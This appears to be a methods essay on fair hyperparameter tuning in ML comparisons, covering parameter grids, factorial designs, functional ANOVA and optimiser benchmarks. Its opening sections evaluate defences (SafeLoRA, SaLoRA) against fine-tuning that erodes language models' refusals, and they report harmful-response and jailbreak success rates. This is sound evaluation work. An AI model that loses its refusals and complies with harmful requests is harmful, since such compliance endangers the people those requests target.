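The SafeLoRA paper reports that the method had to correct about 11% of layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama-3, and relates this to the strength of each model's original alignment. But on the harmful examples, Llama-3 was trained at 20 times Llama-2's learning rate, so its adapter may have needed more correction because training had changed it more.

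SafeLoRA raises a similar question because its formula changes the update's size as well as its direction. C isn't a true projection, since doubling V doubles C and therefore the corrected update. A useful control would multiply the same layers' updates by a constant, chosen to match the size SafeLoRA gives them.

Li and colleagues criticise SafeLoRA because its performance depends on its settings. Their own method, SaLoRA, requires choosing a "safety rank", the number of directions it removes, although they say it needs no additional hyperparameters. SaLoRA's fixed matrix also changes the adapter's gradients, so a learning rate tuned for ordinary LoRA may not suit it.

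### SafeLoRA and ordinary LoRA under shared settings

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models, and left SaLoRA out. They chose tasks with checkable answers so that they could select the rank, layers and number of epochs by accuracy. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, then judged the models' responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts. Each cell below gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful responses, both in per cent:

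| Model and task | Original model | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Qwen 4B, school maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen 8B, science with reasoning | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen 8B, multiple-choice science | 86.4 / 6.8 | 91.0 / 35.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 | 91.5 / 18.3 |

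When Llama is fine-tuned on school maths, SafeLoRA more than halves the share of harmful responses at almost the same accuracy. Choosing its safest checkpoint lowers accuracy by another 18 points and prevents only about a dozen more harmful responses. A paper that reported the safety of the safest checkpoint with the accuracy of the other would overstate how well the method works, because no single checkpoint achieved both.

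On the same task, SafeLoRA made Qwen 4B both safer and more accurate. If changing the adapter after training improves accuracy on the task it was trained for, the original run was probably not well tuned. All the runs used a learning rate of 0.0002, and a lower rate might have produced some of the same gains. Some runs also used a batch size of 8 or 4 instead of 16 to fit in the processor's memory, which means two or four times as many steps at the same learning rate.

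The 35.8% in the last row results mostly from a measurement problem. After training on questions with one-letter answers, the Qwen models often gave single-character replies to the safety prompts as well, and Llama Guard classified many of these as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, to expose such failures.

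Even when the answers are coherent, the choice of harmful prompts can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. After training on school maths, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

### Noise from seeds, temperature and epochs

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary with incidental changes such as the random seed. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly with five random seeds each, saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, and tested the checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case, but the amount varied. For the Llama model on Dolly, it ranged from 73% to 82% when only the seed and the sampled answers changed.

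That was the most extreme case. If the scores are roughly normal, a nine-point range across five runs implies a standard deviation of about four points. With one run per method, a difference of up to about 11 points could be noise. Five runs per method would reduce that to five or six points.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had a less consistent effect. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The ranges across seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher who tested only one fine-tuned Llama model could have reached the opposite conclusion. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before, so error bars measured on the original model are too narrow for its fine-tuned versions.

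The size of this noise changes with the number of epochs, and studies disagree about how harmfulness itself changes. Fraser and colleagues found that it rose or stayed level as training continued, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. They may disagree partly because they judged harmfulness differently. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful content, and in their 1-billion-parameter Llama model the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

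The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a linear decay over all five epochs, so the rate was still about 84% of its peak at their first checkpoint. A one-epoch run that completed its decay might have produced a safer model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a smaller batch than Fraser and colleagues and ten times the learning rate.

### Comparing fine-tuning objectives

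The training objective, the loss that fine-tuning minimises, may also affect refusals. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. These included ordinary supervised training, supervised training with a KL penalty, DPO, ORPO (which adds a preference term to the supervised loss), and inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly request bad behaviour so that the model learns to associate it with the request.

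With up to 50,000 tokens, jailbreak prompts succeeded about equally often against all the models. From 200,000 tokens, the researchers report sharp differences, with success rising fastest after supervised training and DPO and staying lowest after ORPO. A comparison at only one small token budget would not have shown these differences.

Every objective used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 2, although the best settings may differ between objectives. ORPO learned more slowly at small budgets. After 800,000 tokens of school maths, the ORPO model had 60.0% accuracy and an 8.7% attack success rate, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. ORPO's slightly lower attack success rate could come from having learned less. Vennemeyer and colleagues plot attack success against accuracy, so readers can see when a safer model is also less accurate, but they don't report tuning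 each objective separately.

The training data also differed, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as examples to reject. This gave them direct safety information that supervised training lacked.

The averages across budgets don't fit the paper's conclusions well. On school maths, the attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised training and 11.5% for the KL penalty, which the researchers describe as protective. On the other three datasets, every average fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with confidence intervals of nearly two points either way. The printed KL loss also subtracts the divergence, which would reward moving away from the original model. This is probably a misprint, but it's worth checking in the code.

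### What a defence comparison should report

At a minimum, a study that claims to preserve refusals should give:

- **The undefended baseline at its best.** This includes runs with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, compared with the defence at equal task performance.
- **Task accuracy and safety for the same checkpoint.** The study should state how it chose that checkpoint, and the final safety test should use different questions from those used to choose it.
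- **All training settings for every method.** These include the learning rate, schedule, batch size, steps, adapted layers, rank and LoRA multiplier, along with the range searched for each method and for the defence's own settings.
- **The original model's score on the same test.** Without it, a reader can't tell how much safety there was to lose.
- **The harmful questions, the judge and the sampling temperature.** The results should separate refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and incoherent ones.
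- **Results from several training seeds.** Repeated sampling from one fine-tuned model doesn't show how much another training run would differ.

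## Laying out a grid when settings are coupled

A team that wants well-tuned baselines has to plan the tuning before it starts training. Suppose it wants to know whether three data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing training text) rank the same way in small and large models. It plans to train models on each recipe at widths 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which makes a grid of 12 cells. One run per cell would take little compute, but the best learning rate may differ between widths and between recipes.

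### Sorting the settings

The first step is to sort every setting by its role, using the scheme from the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023). The team starts by planning to tune every setting it isn't studying. It then fixes settings one at a time and records how each choice limits the conclusion.

| Setting | Role | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Width and data recipe | Under study | |
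| Peak learning rate | Tuned for each cell | |
| Weight-decay coefficient | Adjusted by a rule that keeps η·λ constant | Depends on the rule |
| Token budget | Fixed at 10 billion | Wider models get fewer tokens per parameter, and longer runs may rank the recipes differently |
| Schedule | Fixed, decaying to zero at the last step | Applies to finished runs |
| Batch size and optimiser | Fixed | Applies to this pair of choices |
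| Depth | Fixed | Covers wider models, not deeper ones |

In Google's scheme, whether to use a regulariser such as dropout can be the question under study, while its strength is a setting to tune. Different settings can also share a name. The learning rates that work well for Adam and for Nesterov momentum, an older optimiser, typically differ by several orders of magnitude, so comparing them requires a separate learning-rate range for each optimiser.

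Tuning every setting would remove the caveats, but a fixed number of runs soon covers too few combinations. With five values per setting, a full sweep takes five runs per cell for one setting, 25 for two and 125 for three. A team that spreads 25 runs per cell over three settings may tune some variants well and others badly, which is the problem it wanted to avoid.

### Four ways to handle a coupled setting

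| Method | Runs needed, with five learning rates | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep it in every cell | 5 per cell | There are few cells, or no reliable rule | High cost, which tempts teams to try too few values |
| Transfer it by a rule and spot-check | 5 for each sweep on a small model, then 1 per cell and 2 per check | Others have tested the rule on similar models | The rule fails in a cell that nobody checked |
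| Predict it from a fitted law | Often 15 or more small runs, then 1 per cell | The large runs cost too much to repeat | The law doesn't fit the new data, schedule or optimiser |
| Freeze it and make a conditional claim | 1 per cell | The coupling is weak, or the team will use the frozen value anyway | Readers forget the condition |

Sweeping is the only one of these methods that requires no assumption about how the best value moves. Transfer takes much less compute. There are usable transfer rules for width, run length and batch size, though earlier sections describe cases where each fails.

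A fitted law can be specific to the experiments behind it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fits loss as a function of learning rate and batch size for models with about 5 and 10 billion total parameters, then extrapolates the lowest points. The resulting law depended strongly on its functional form and on the dataset used to measure the loss. For a batch of 33 million tokens, it gave a learning rate of 0.00051. A published formula from another model, Laguna, gave 0.00016, or about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule. The corrected value is still 0.7 doublings lower, a difference that would raise the loss by about 0.005 if the curvature is 0.01.

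Holding a setting fixed is legitimate if the conclusion is limited to the value used. *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, tried seven batch sizes from 4 to 256 examples at a single learning rate. It states that the results describe those pairs of batch size and learning rate, not the effect of batch size alone. Dang and colleagues found that the best optimiser can depend on batch size, so conclusions from comparing optimisers at one batch size should likewise be limited to that size.

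To choose between these methods, a team can start from the smallest effect it needs to detect, δ. If the loss bowl has curvature a, the added loss stays below δ/4 when the rate is within √(δ/(4a)) doublings of its best value. With a curvature of 0.01, the rate can be off by 0.7 doublings when δ is 0.02, and by 0.35 when δ is 0.005. If the best rate probably moves less than this across the grid, the team can freeze the rate.

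### Fitting a parabola

A sweep gives the loss at a handful of learning rates, and the best rate usually lies between two of them. To estimate it, let x be the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate and fit

L = a·x² + b·x + c

by least squares. The lowest point is at x\* = −b/(2a), where the loss is c − b²/(4a). Take these invented results for one cell:

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
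|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, counted from 0.004 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Final loss | 2.954 | 2.914 | 2.903 | 2.906 | 2.928 |

The fit gives a = 0.0099, b = −0.006 and c = 2.901. The lowest point is 0.3 doublings above 0.004, at a learning rate of about 0.0049, with a loss of 2.900.

For five rates a factor of two apart, the standard error of the best rate, in doublings, is approximately

(σ/a)·√(1/40 + x\*²/14)

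where σ is the standard deviation of the loss between random seeds. If σ is 0.003, the standard error here is 0.05 doublings, or about 4%. Had the lowest point been at the edge of the sweep, at x\* = 2, it would have been 0.17. It's better to measure σ by repeating runs than to infer it from how well the curve fits, because five points and three coefficients leave little information about noise.

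The fitted minimum is also a useful estimate of how good the variant is. Because all five runs contribute to it, its standard error is about 0.7σ, the same as for the average of two runs at the best rate.

Both error estimates assume that the curve is a parabola, which is usually reasonable near the optimum. *Let's Scale Step by Step* fitted parabolas to the losses at four learning rates and found that the measured losses at a fifth rate, between two of the others, fell on the curves for both model sizes and all four token budgets. But a single diverged run can spoil the fit. If the run at 0.016 had ended at a loss of 3.5, the estimated best learning rate would have been 0.0027 instead of 0.0049. So the team should report diverged runs but leave them out of the fit, and check that there is at least one good run on each side of the lowest point.

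When the lowest loss is at the edge of the range, the team should extend the range in that direction until the loss rises. They shouldn't extrapolate the parabola instead, because no runs have tested its shape there. Google's guide describes one exception. If every run above some learning rate diverges and the best runs are right at that boundary, the model may be too unstable to train at the higher rates that would otherwise work best. A longer warmup might help in that case, but extending the sweep won't.

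The same caution applies when comparing best learning rates between cells. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the scaling exponents for the best learning rate and batch size varied slightly with model size, but their 99% confidence intervals often overlapped. The researchers conclude that model size probably has no effect on the exponents, but that they would need more data to be sure. The overlap alone is equally consistent with a small shift.

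### Equal tuning budgets

Every variant should get the same number of runs, the same spacing between values and the same rule for picking the winner. Otherwise the variant with more runs benefits from luck. If every setting tried is equally good and only the seed differs, the best of five runs will be about 1.2σ below the average and the best of 20 about 1.9σ below it, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ at 0.003, a method tuned with 20 runs will look 0.002 better than an equally good baseline tuned with five.

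A new method often has a coefficient that the baseline lacks. If its developers try five learning rates at each of three values of that coefficient, the baseline should also get 15 runs, which could cover a wider range of learning rates or another setting such as weight decay.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good tuning, because some variants are more sensitive to their hyperparameters than others. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compared batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 with Adam. At a batch size of one, the loss stayed close to its best value across all the learning rates and averaging coefficients tested. At larger batch sizes, it rose sharply away from the optimum. Five widely spaced learning rates might therefore be enough for the small batch but miss the best rate for the large one. A fair rule is to start every variant with the same sweep, extend it wherever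 the best value is at the edge, and report the results before and after the extension.

Retraining the winner with a fresh seed removes the luck in picking it, provided the team judges the variant by the new run alone. It doesn't show whether a repeated search would have picked a different setting. Google's guide calls the variation between repeated searches study variance, and says it can be larger or smaller than the variation between seeds.

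### A costed grid

With five learning rates in each of the 12 cells, the full sweep takes 60 runs. The team could instead sweep only at width 256, which takes 15 runs for three recipes at five rates each. It would then use a width rule to convert each recipe's best rate for the other widths and train once in each of the nine remaining cells. At width 2,048, it would also train each recipe at half and double the converted rate, which adds six runs and brings the total to 30.

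To compare the compute, suppose that all runs use the same number of tokens and that the cost of a run grows with the square of the width. Counting a run at width 256 as one unit:

| Part of the plan | Runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 60 | 1,275 |
| Transfer plan: sweep at width 256 | 15 | 15 |
| Transfer plan: one run in each other cell | 9 | 252 |
| Transfer plan: bracket at width 2,048 | 6 | 384 |
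| Transfer plan in total | 30 | 651 |
| Second seed for the chosen rate in each cell, under either plan | 12 | 255 |

With second seeds included, the team is choosing between 72 runs and 42. The bracket takes more than half of the transfer plan's compute, while the small sweep takes only 2%, so the team can make the small sweep thorough. Testing nine rates with two seeds each would add 39 runs but only 6% more compute.

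The bracket succeeds if, for each recipe, the converted rate gives the lowest loss of the three. On a symmetric bowl, this means that the best rate is within half a doubling of the converted one, which costs at most 0.0025 at a curvature of 0.01. A failed bracket might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Learning rate at width 2,048 | Half the converted rate | Converted rate | Double | Four times (added afterwards) |
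|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.832 | 2.806 | 2.800 | 2.814 |

Because the lowest of the first three losses was at the edge, the team trained a fourth model, and the loss rose again. For three rates a factor of two apart, the fitted parabola has its lowest point at

(L_half − L_double) / (2·(L_half − 2·L_converted + L_double))

doublings above the middle rate. Here that is 0.032/0.040, or 0.8 doublings, so the converted rate raised the loss by about 0.006.

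What the team should do next depends on which recipes failed:

- If all three recipes fail in the same direction by a similar amount, the width rule is off. A drift of 0.8 doublings over three doublings of width is about 0.27 per doubling, so the team raises the rates at widths 512 and 1,024 by 0.27 and 0.53 doublings. At width 2,048 it can keep the runs at double the converted rate, which are within 0.001 of the lowest loss. Closing the three brackets takes three extra runs.
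- If one recipe fails, the way its best rate changes with width differs from the others. The team sweeps that recipe at every width, which takes ten extra runs and brings the total to 40.
- If the recipes fail in different directions, or the curves are jagged, no simple correction will do, and the team completes the full sweep. It can reuse the earlier runs as long as it spaced all the rates by factors of two, so the total is still 60.

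The team should therefore train the bracketed models before those at the middle widths. If the width rule is off, the team can then correct the rates for the middle widths before using them, and the total is 33 runs instead of 39. The team should run second seeds only after the rates are final.

### Factorial designs and aliasing

The 12 cells form a full factorial design, in which every width appears with every recipe. This lets the team measure whether the recipe's effect changes with width, and use each run in both the width and recipe comparisons. With two seeds per cell, a comparison of two recipes averaged over all widths uses eight runs per recipe and has a standard error of σ/2, compared with σ at a single width.

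A full factorial design runs every combination of settings, so ten on-off choices require 1,024 runs. A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen subset, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, explains this with three factors, each with two levels written as −1 and +1. Instead of all eight combinations, the experimenter runs the four in which the third factor's level equals the product of the other two.

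Suppose that the factors are learning rate, width and data recipe, and that the new recipe has no effect at all. The wide model needs the low rate and the narrow one needs the high rate:

| Learning rate | Width | Recipe (product of the other two) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−1) | Narrow (−1) | New (+1) | 3.04 |
| Low (−1) | Wide (+1) | Old (−1) | 2.90 |
| High (+1) | Narrow (−1) | Old (−1) | 3.00 |
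| High (+1) | Wide (+1) | New (+1) | 2.98 |

The average loss is 0.06 higher with the new recipe (3.01) than with the old one (2.95) because both models trained with the new recipe had the wrong learning rate for their width. In the four combinations left out, the new recipe's average loss would have been lower by the same amount, so the average difference between the recipes over all eight would have been zero.

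Such designs assume what NIST calls sparsity of effects, which here means that the interaction is small compared with the main effect aliased with it. This is usually a bad assumption for the learning rate and width of a language model.

Running a larger fraction of the combinations can keep the most important effects from being aliased with one another. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies five changes to small language models, each switched on or off, and runs 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. This resolution V design separates all five single effects and all ten pairwise interactions from one another, but it aliases each single effect with the interaction of the other four switches, and each pairwise interaction with the interaction of the other three. With an intercept, the model has 16 coefficients for 16 configurations, so it always fits the averages perfectly,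 and the fit can't be used to check whether the higher-order interactions are small. The only measure of noise comes from the differences between the two seeds.

In a factorial design over other settings, the learning rate still needs tuning, either as a factor with at least three levels or with its own sweep within each configuration. Two levels aren't enough because two rates on opposite sides of the optimum can give the same loss, which makes the learning rate look as if it has no effect.

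### Space-filling designs

A regular grid of five learning rates and five batch sizes takes 25 runs but tests only five values of each. A space-filling design spreads 25 points evenly over the same ranges, so nearly every run tests a new value of both. Sobol sequences, which are fixed lists of well-spread points, are a common way to do this. *CWM* (2025), which describes a language model for research on code, sampled batch sizes and learning rates from Sobol sequences at each of several scales, shifting the ranges towards larger batches and lower learning rates as models grew.

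They found that a wide range of settings came within 1% of the best loss, and that results worsened rapidly outside that range. This is reassuring for someone who needs one good configuration, but 1% of a loss of 2.5 is 0.025, which is larger than many of the differences that grids are meant to detect.

Google's guide recommends this kind of search while a team is still exploring. When there are too many variants for separate sweeps, it suggests sampling the variants and their tuning settings together, with equal coverage of each variant. The team then plots the best run for each variant. Spreading runs evenly becomes wasteful when there are many settings. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for each type of component, random search was highly inefficient because training diverged beyond sharp boundaries. Searching locally around good settings worked better.

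### Ranking interactions with functional ANOVA

After a large sweep, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) can estimate which settings and combinations mattered most. It splits the results into an overall mean, a part for each setting and a part for each combination:

f(θ) = f₀ + Σ f_j(θ_j) + Σ f_jk(θ_j, θ_k) + …

The part for one setting is the average result at each of its values, taken over all values of the other settings, minus the overall mean. The part for a pair of settings is the average result at each combination of their values, minus the overall mean and the two settings' individual parts. Each part's importance is its share of the total variance.

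The four losses in the aliasing example can serve as a test case because the recipe had no effect. Their mean is 2.98. Width moves the loss by 0.04 in either direction, the learning rate by 0.01 and their interaction by 0.03. Squaring these effects gives their shares of the variance, which are about 62% for width, 4% for the learning rate and 35% for the interaction. The learning rate has little effect on average across widths, but choosing the wrong one raises the wide model's loss by 0.08.

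Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, made the method practical for incomplete sweeps. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the available runs and calculated the averages from its predictions. They tested this on a topic model, a statistical model of the themes in a set of documents, for which the results of all 288 settings in a grid were known. When they fitted the forest to 100 randomly chosen settings, its averages closely matched the true ones. Batch size explained 65% of the variation in how well the model predicted text, and its interaction with a forgetting rate explained another 18%, because the forgetting rate mattered much more with small batches.

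These percentages depend heavily on the range of values in the sweep. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that the learning rate was the most important setting, followed by the shape of the schedule, while weight decay had almost no importance. But the grid included only weight decays of 0, 0.00001 and 0.01. Even at the highest learning rate tested, 0.005, a decay of 0.01 in the PyTorch form takes about 20,000 steps to have its full effect. A grid that included the usual 0.1 might have given a different result.

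A few terrible runs can also dominate the variance. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) found that outliers, which occurred only for a few combinations of settings, made each setting look unimportant on its own. It recommends repeating the analysis on the best configurations alone. Hutter and colleagues similarly cap bad results at a chosen value. For one optimisation program, single settings explained 55% of the variation overall but only 2% among the best quarter of configurations.

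Without repeated runs, a grid can't fully separate interactions between settings from random noise. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) analyses a grid of learning rate, weight decay and a data setting for bilingual models. At 380 and 600 million parameters, the individual effects of these settings explained more than 69% of the variance in Arabic validation loss. At 1.43 billion, they explained 12% and pairwise interactions explained 50%. The remaining 39% combined the three-way interaction with noise, so the couplings may have become much stronger in the largest model, or its results may have been noisier.

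*From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out that the method also doesn't show which way to change a setting. For example, it can show that the learning rate matters, but not whether to raise or lower it. It works best for deciding which settings to tune together in the next round, while plots of the individual sweeps show which values to use.

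### When the outcome is a behaviour

Most tuning aims for the lowest loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, for instance, treat validation loss as a strong indicator of later performance. But a team may care about how often a model refuses harmful requests or gives misaligned answers, and the learning rate with the lowest loss has no special significance for those outcomes. Even in a simple system, the importance of a setting can depend on which outcome is measured. When Hutter and colleagues analysed the running time of their topic model instead of its predictions, the share of variation explained by batch size fell from 65% to 21%, and the forgetting rate became the most important setting at 54%.

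Because loss is flat near its minimum, it also leaves the learning rate rather loosely determined. In this invented example, two fine-tuning datasets give the same held-out loss at every rate:

| Learning rate relative to the best | Loss | Harmful answers, dataset A | Harmful answers, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 18% | 12% |
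| 4 | 1.24 | 27% | 13% |

A study that used only the learning rate with the lowest loss would report no difference between the datasets. Dataset A looks safer at half that rate and dataset B looks safer at double, although the loss is only 0.01 higher in both cases. The main finding is that harm rises faster with the learning rate for dataset A, which only a sweep would show.

The team should therefore choose in advance how much extra loss it will accept, then report the behaviour at every rate within that limit. If one variant is safer at all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. If the variants' order changes with the rate, the report should include the whole curve. Fitting a parabola to the behaviour usually makes no sense, because harm may keep rising with the rate without reaching an optimum. Choosing the rate that makes a variant look safest is worse, unless the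 team does the same for every variant and tests the winners on new prompts.

This increases the number of runs the grid needs. The 30-run plan has only one learning rate per cell at the middle widths, which is too few to show a trend in behaviour. Bracketing every cell at the three larger widths takes 27 runs, and the sweep at width 256 brings the total to 42. Seeds also matter more, because the noise Fraser and colleagues found between fine-tuning runs can be as large as the gap between the two datasets at half the best rate. A consistent trend across several rates is therefore stronger evidence than the difference in any one cell.

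## Judging a published comparison

A reader who can't rerun an experiment can still check how the researchers tuned it. The appendix often lists the ranges they searched, the values they chose and the number of runs each variant got. These are the main things to look for:

| Check | Warning sign | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Which settings stayed fixed | One set of values for every variant | One variant is better at those values |
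| Who tuned each variant | The baseline's settings come from an older paper, or the new method got more runs | The new method beats that particular recipe |
| Where the best value lies in the sweep | At the edge, or the paper gives no range | The variant can do at least this well |
| Whether the runs had finished | Losses from checkpoints partway through | One variant was ahead at that step |
| How large the gap is | No larger than the likely cost of mistuning | None about which variant is better |

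Comparisons of optimisers are a good test case. Researchers regularly propose replacements for AdamW, and retuning has repeatedly changed the ranking.

### Which settings the researchers tuned

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than plain gradient descent on every task they tried. They tuned the learning rate and its decay but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimisers, tuned only the learning rate for its baseline results.

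Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated some of both sets of experiments and then widened the search. They expected this to matter because Adam can imitate momentum, an older method that follows a running average of past gradients. With m for that average and v for the average squared gradient, Adam's step is

η·m/(√v + ε)

If Adam's ε is much larger than √v, its step is nearly (η/ε)·m, which is momentum with a learning rate of η/ε. Sufficiently tuned, Adam therefore can't do worse than momentum. If Adam does worse in a comparison, the hyperparameter search missed the settings that would have matched momentum's result.

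On an image classifier, Choi and colleagues reproduced Adam's disadvantage when they tuned only the initial learning rate, but it disappeared when they also tuned momentum and ε. On a small language model trained on *War and Peace*, plain gradient descent did slightly better than Adam when they tuned only the learning rate, but came last when they tuned everything. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so the usual default of 10⁻⁸ could put Adam at a large disadvantage. These models are small by current standards, and the study didn't vary the batch size.

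It also matters who did the tuning. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) warns that people may be better at tuning methods they know, and may have an incentive to tune their preferred method well. Copying a baseline from an older paper can bias the comparison in the same way.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several papers had compared new optimisers with AdamW at the GPT-3 recipe's learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning that learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speed-up as large as many of those papers claimed for their own methods.

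A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In Wen and colleagues' tuning example for a small model, the best learning rate was 0.008, which is 3.7 doublings above 0.0006. With a curvature of 0.01, using 0.0006 instead would raise the loss by 0.14. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a run of 2.6 billion tokens would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to offset that increase.

Giving both optimisers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

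Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the setup is unusual. Sophia is another proposed replacement for AdamW. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best rate. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

### Whether the search could find the best values

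Choi and colleagues checked that every optimiser's best hyperparameter values lay inside the ranges they searched. They also published the first ranges they tried, some of which they chose badly. Readers can't make this check when a paper lists only the winning values.

The search method matters too. Wen and colleagues tuned one setting at a time and accepted a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This can get stuck when settings are coupled. As an invented example, let x and y be the number of doublings by which the learning rate and weight decay exceed their best values, and suppose the added loss is

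0.01·(x + y)² + 0.0005·(x − y)²

The loss depends mostly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and only slightly on how that product is split between them. A learning rate four times too high combined with a weight decay four times too low adds 0.008 to the loss. Halving the learning rate alone raises the added loss to 0.0145, and so does doubling the weight decay alone. A search that changes one setting at a time therefore stops at the original settings, although changing both together would remove the whole 0.008.

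### Whether the runs had finished

Comparing optimisers partway through training instead of at the end can reverse their ranking. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate decayed. They also found that changing the weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. A plot that stops before the end of the schedule therefore doesn't show which optimiser reaches the lowest final loss.

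### Whether mistuning could explain the gap

Optimiser papers usually report a speed-up instead of a difference in loss. Wen and colleagues calculate the speed-up by fitting AdamW's loss against its token budget at each model size. They then divide the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss by the number that optimiser used.

They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, whose developers had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. The fastest were Muon, SOAP and other matrix-based optimisers, which update each weight matrix as a whole. The table gives their approximate speed-ups by model size. Its last two columns convert these into a loss difference, using the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, and into the learning-rate error that would cost as much at a curvature of 0.01:

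| Parameters | Tokens in a run at 160 per parameter | Speed-up over tuned AdamW | Equivalent loss difference | Equivalent learning-rate error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 21 billion | 1.4 | 0.040 | 2.0 |
| 520 million | 83 billion | 1.3 | 0.019 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 193 billion | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.7 |

(One passage in the paper gives 1.3 for the smallest model.)

The advantage in the two smaller models is well above the 0.003 threshold used in tuning, so it is probably real. No optimiser reached a twofold speed-up. SOAP's developers, who had tuned their baseline separately, had claimed a 1.4-fold speed-up, which was one of the more accurate claims.

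The figure for the largest model is less certain. Wen and colleagues set its hyperparameters with a law fitted to the smaller models. They checked the law with a full sweep only for AdamW at about 20 tokens per parameter, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the predicted settings left Muon's loss 0.005 further above its best than they left AdamW's, Muon's true speed-up would be about 1.2. Mistuning could therefore explain part of the decline in speed-up with model size. Their prediction that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters extrapolates even further.

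A speed-up of 1.1 also has little practical value if each step takes longer. Wen and colleagues measure speed-up in tokens, not time, and cite earlier work showing that good implementations can keep the extra computation of matrix-based optimisers below 10%. An overhead near 10% would cancel the gain. The largest models scored about the same on benchmarks, averaging 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon.

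### Whether the ranking holds at another batch size

Semenov and colleagues ran a benchmark similar to Wen and colleagues' at about the same time, but ranked the optimisers differently. They found that Mars and AdEMAMix, which reduce noise in the updates, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the rankings differ mainly because Semenov's team tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000.

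Dang and colleagues tested this kind of reversal directly. They trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens and retuned five optimisers separately at each of four batch sizes. These are the final losses for the three matrix-based ones at three of those sizes:

| Batch size, in tokens | SOAP | Muon | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | **3.254** | 3.266 | 3.265 |
| 512,000 | **3.276** | 3.277 | 3.281 |
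| 2 million | 3.383 | 3.366 | **3.362** |

They also tuned one setting at a time, accepting a change if it improved the median loss by more than 0.002. SOAP's lead over Shampoo at the smallest batch size (0.011) and Shampoo's lead over SOAP at the largest (0.021) are well above that threshold. SOAP's lead over Muon at 512,000 tokens is only 0.001, too small to show which is better.

Nine settings were tuned for SOAP and six for Shampoo. Tuning more of Shampoo's settings could only have lowered its loss, so the difference can't explain why Shampoo won at a batch size of 2 million tokens, though it might explain part of its deficit at 128,000. The ranking therefore still reverses between the two batch sizes for this model and token budget. The reversal matters most to teams that need large batches to keep many processors busy, because a team free to choose its batch size would get the lowest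 loss from SOAP at 128,000.
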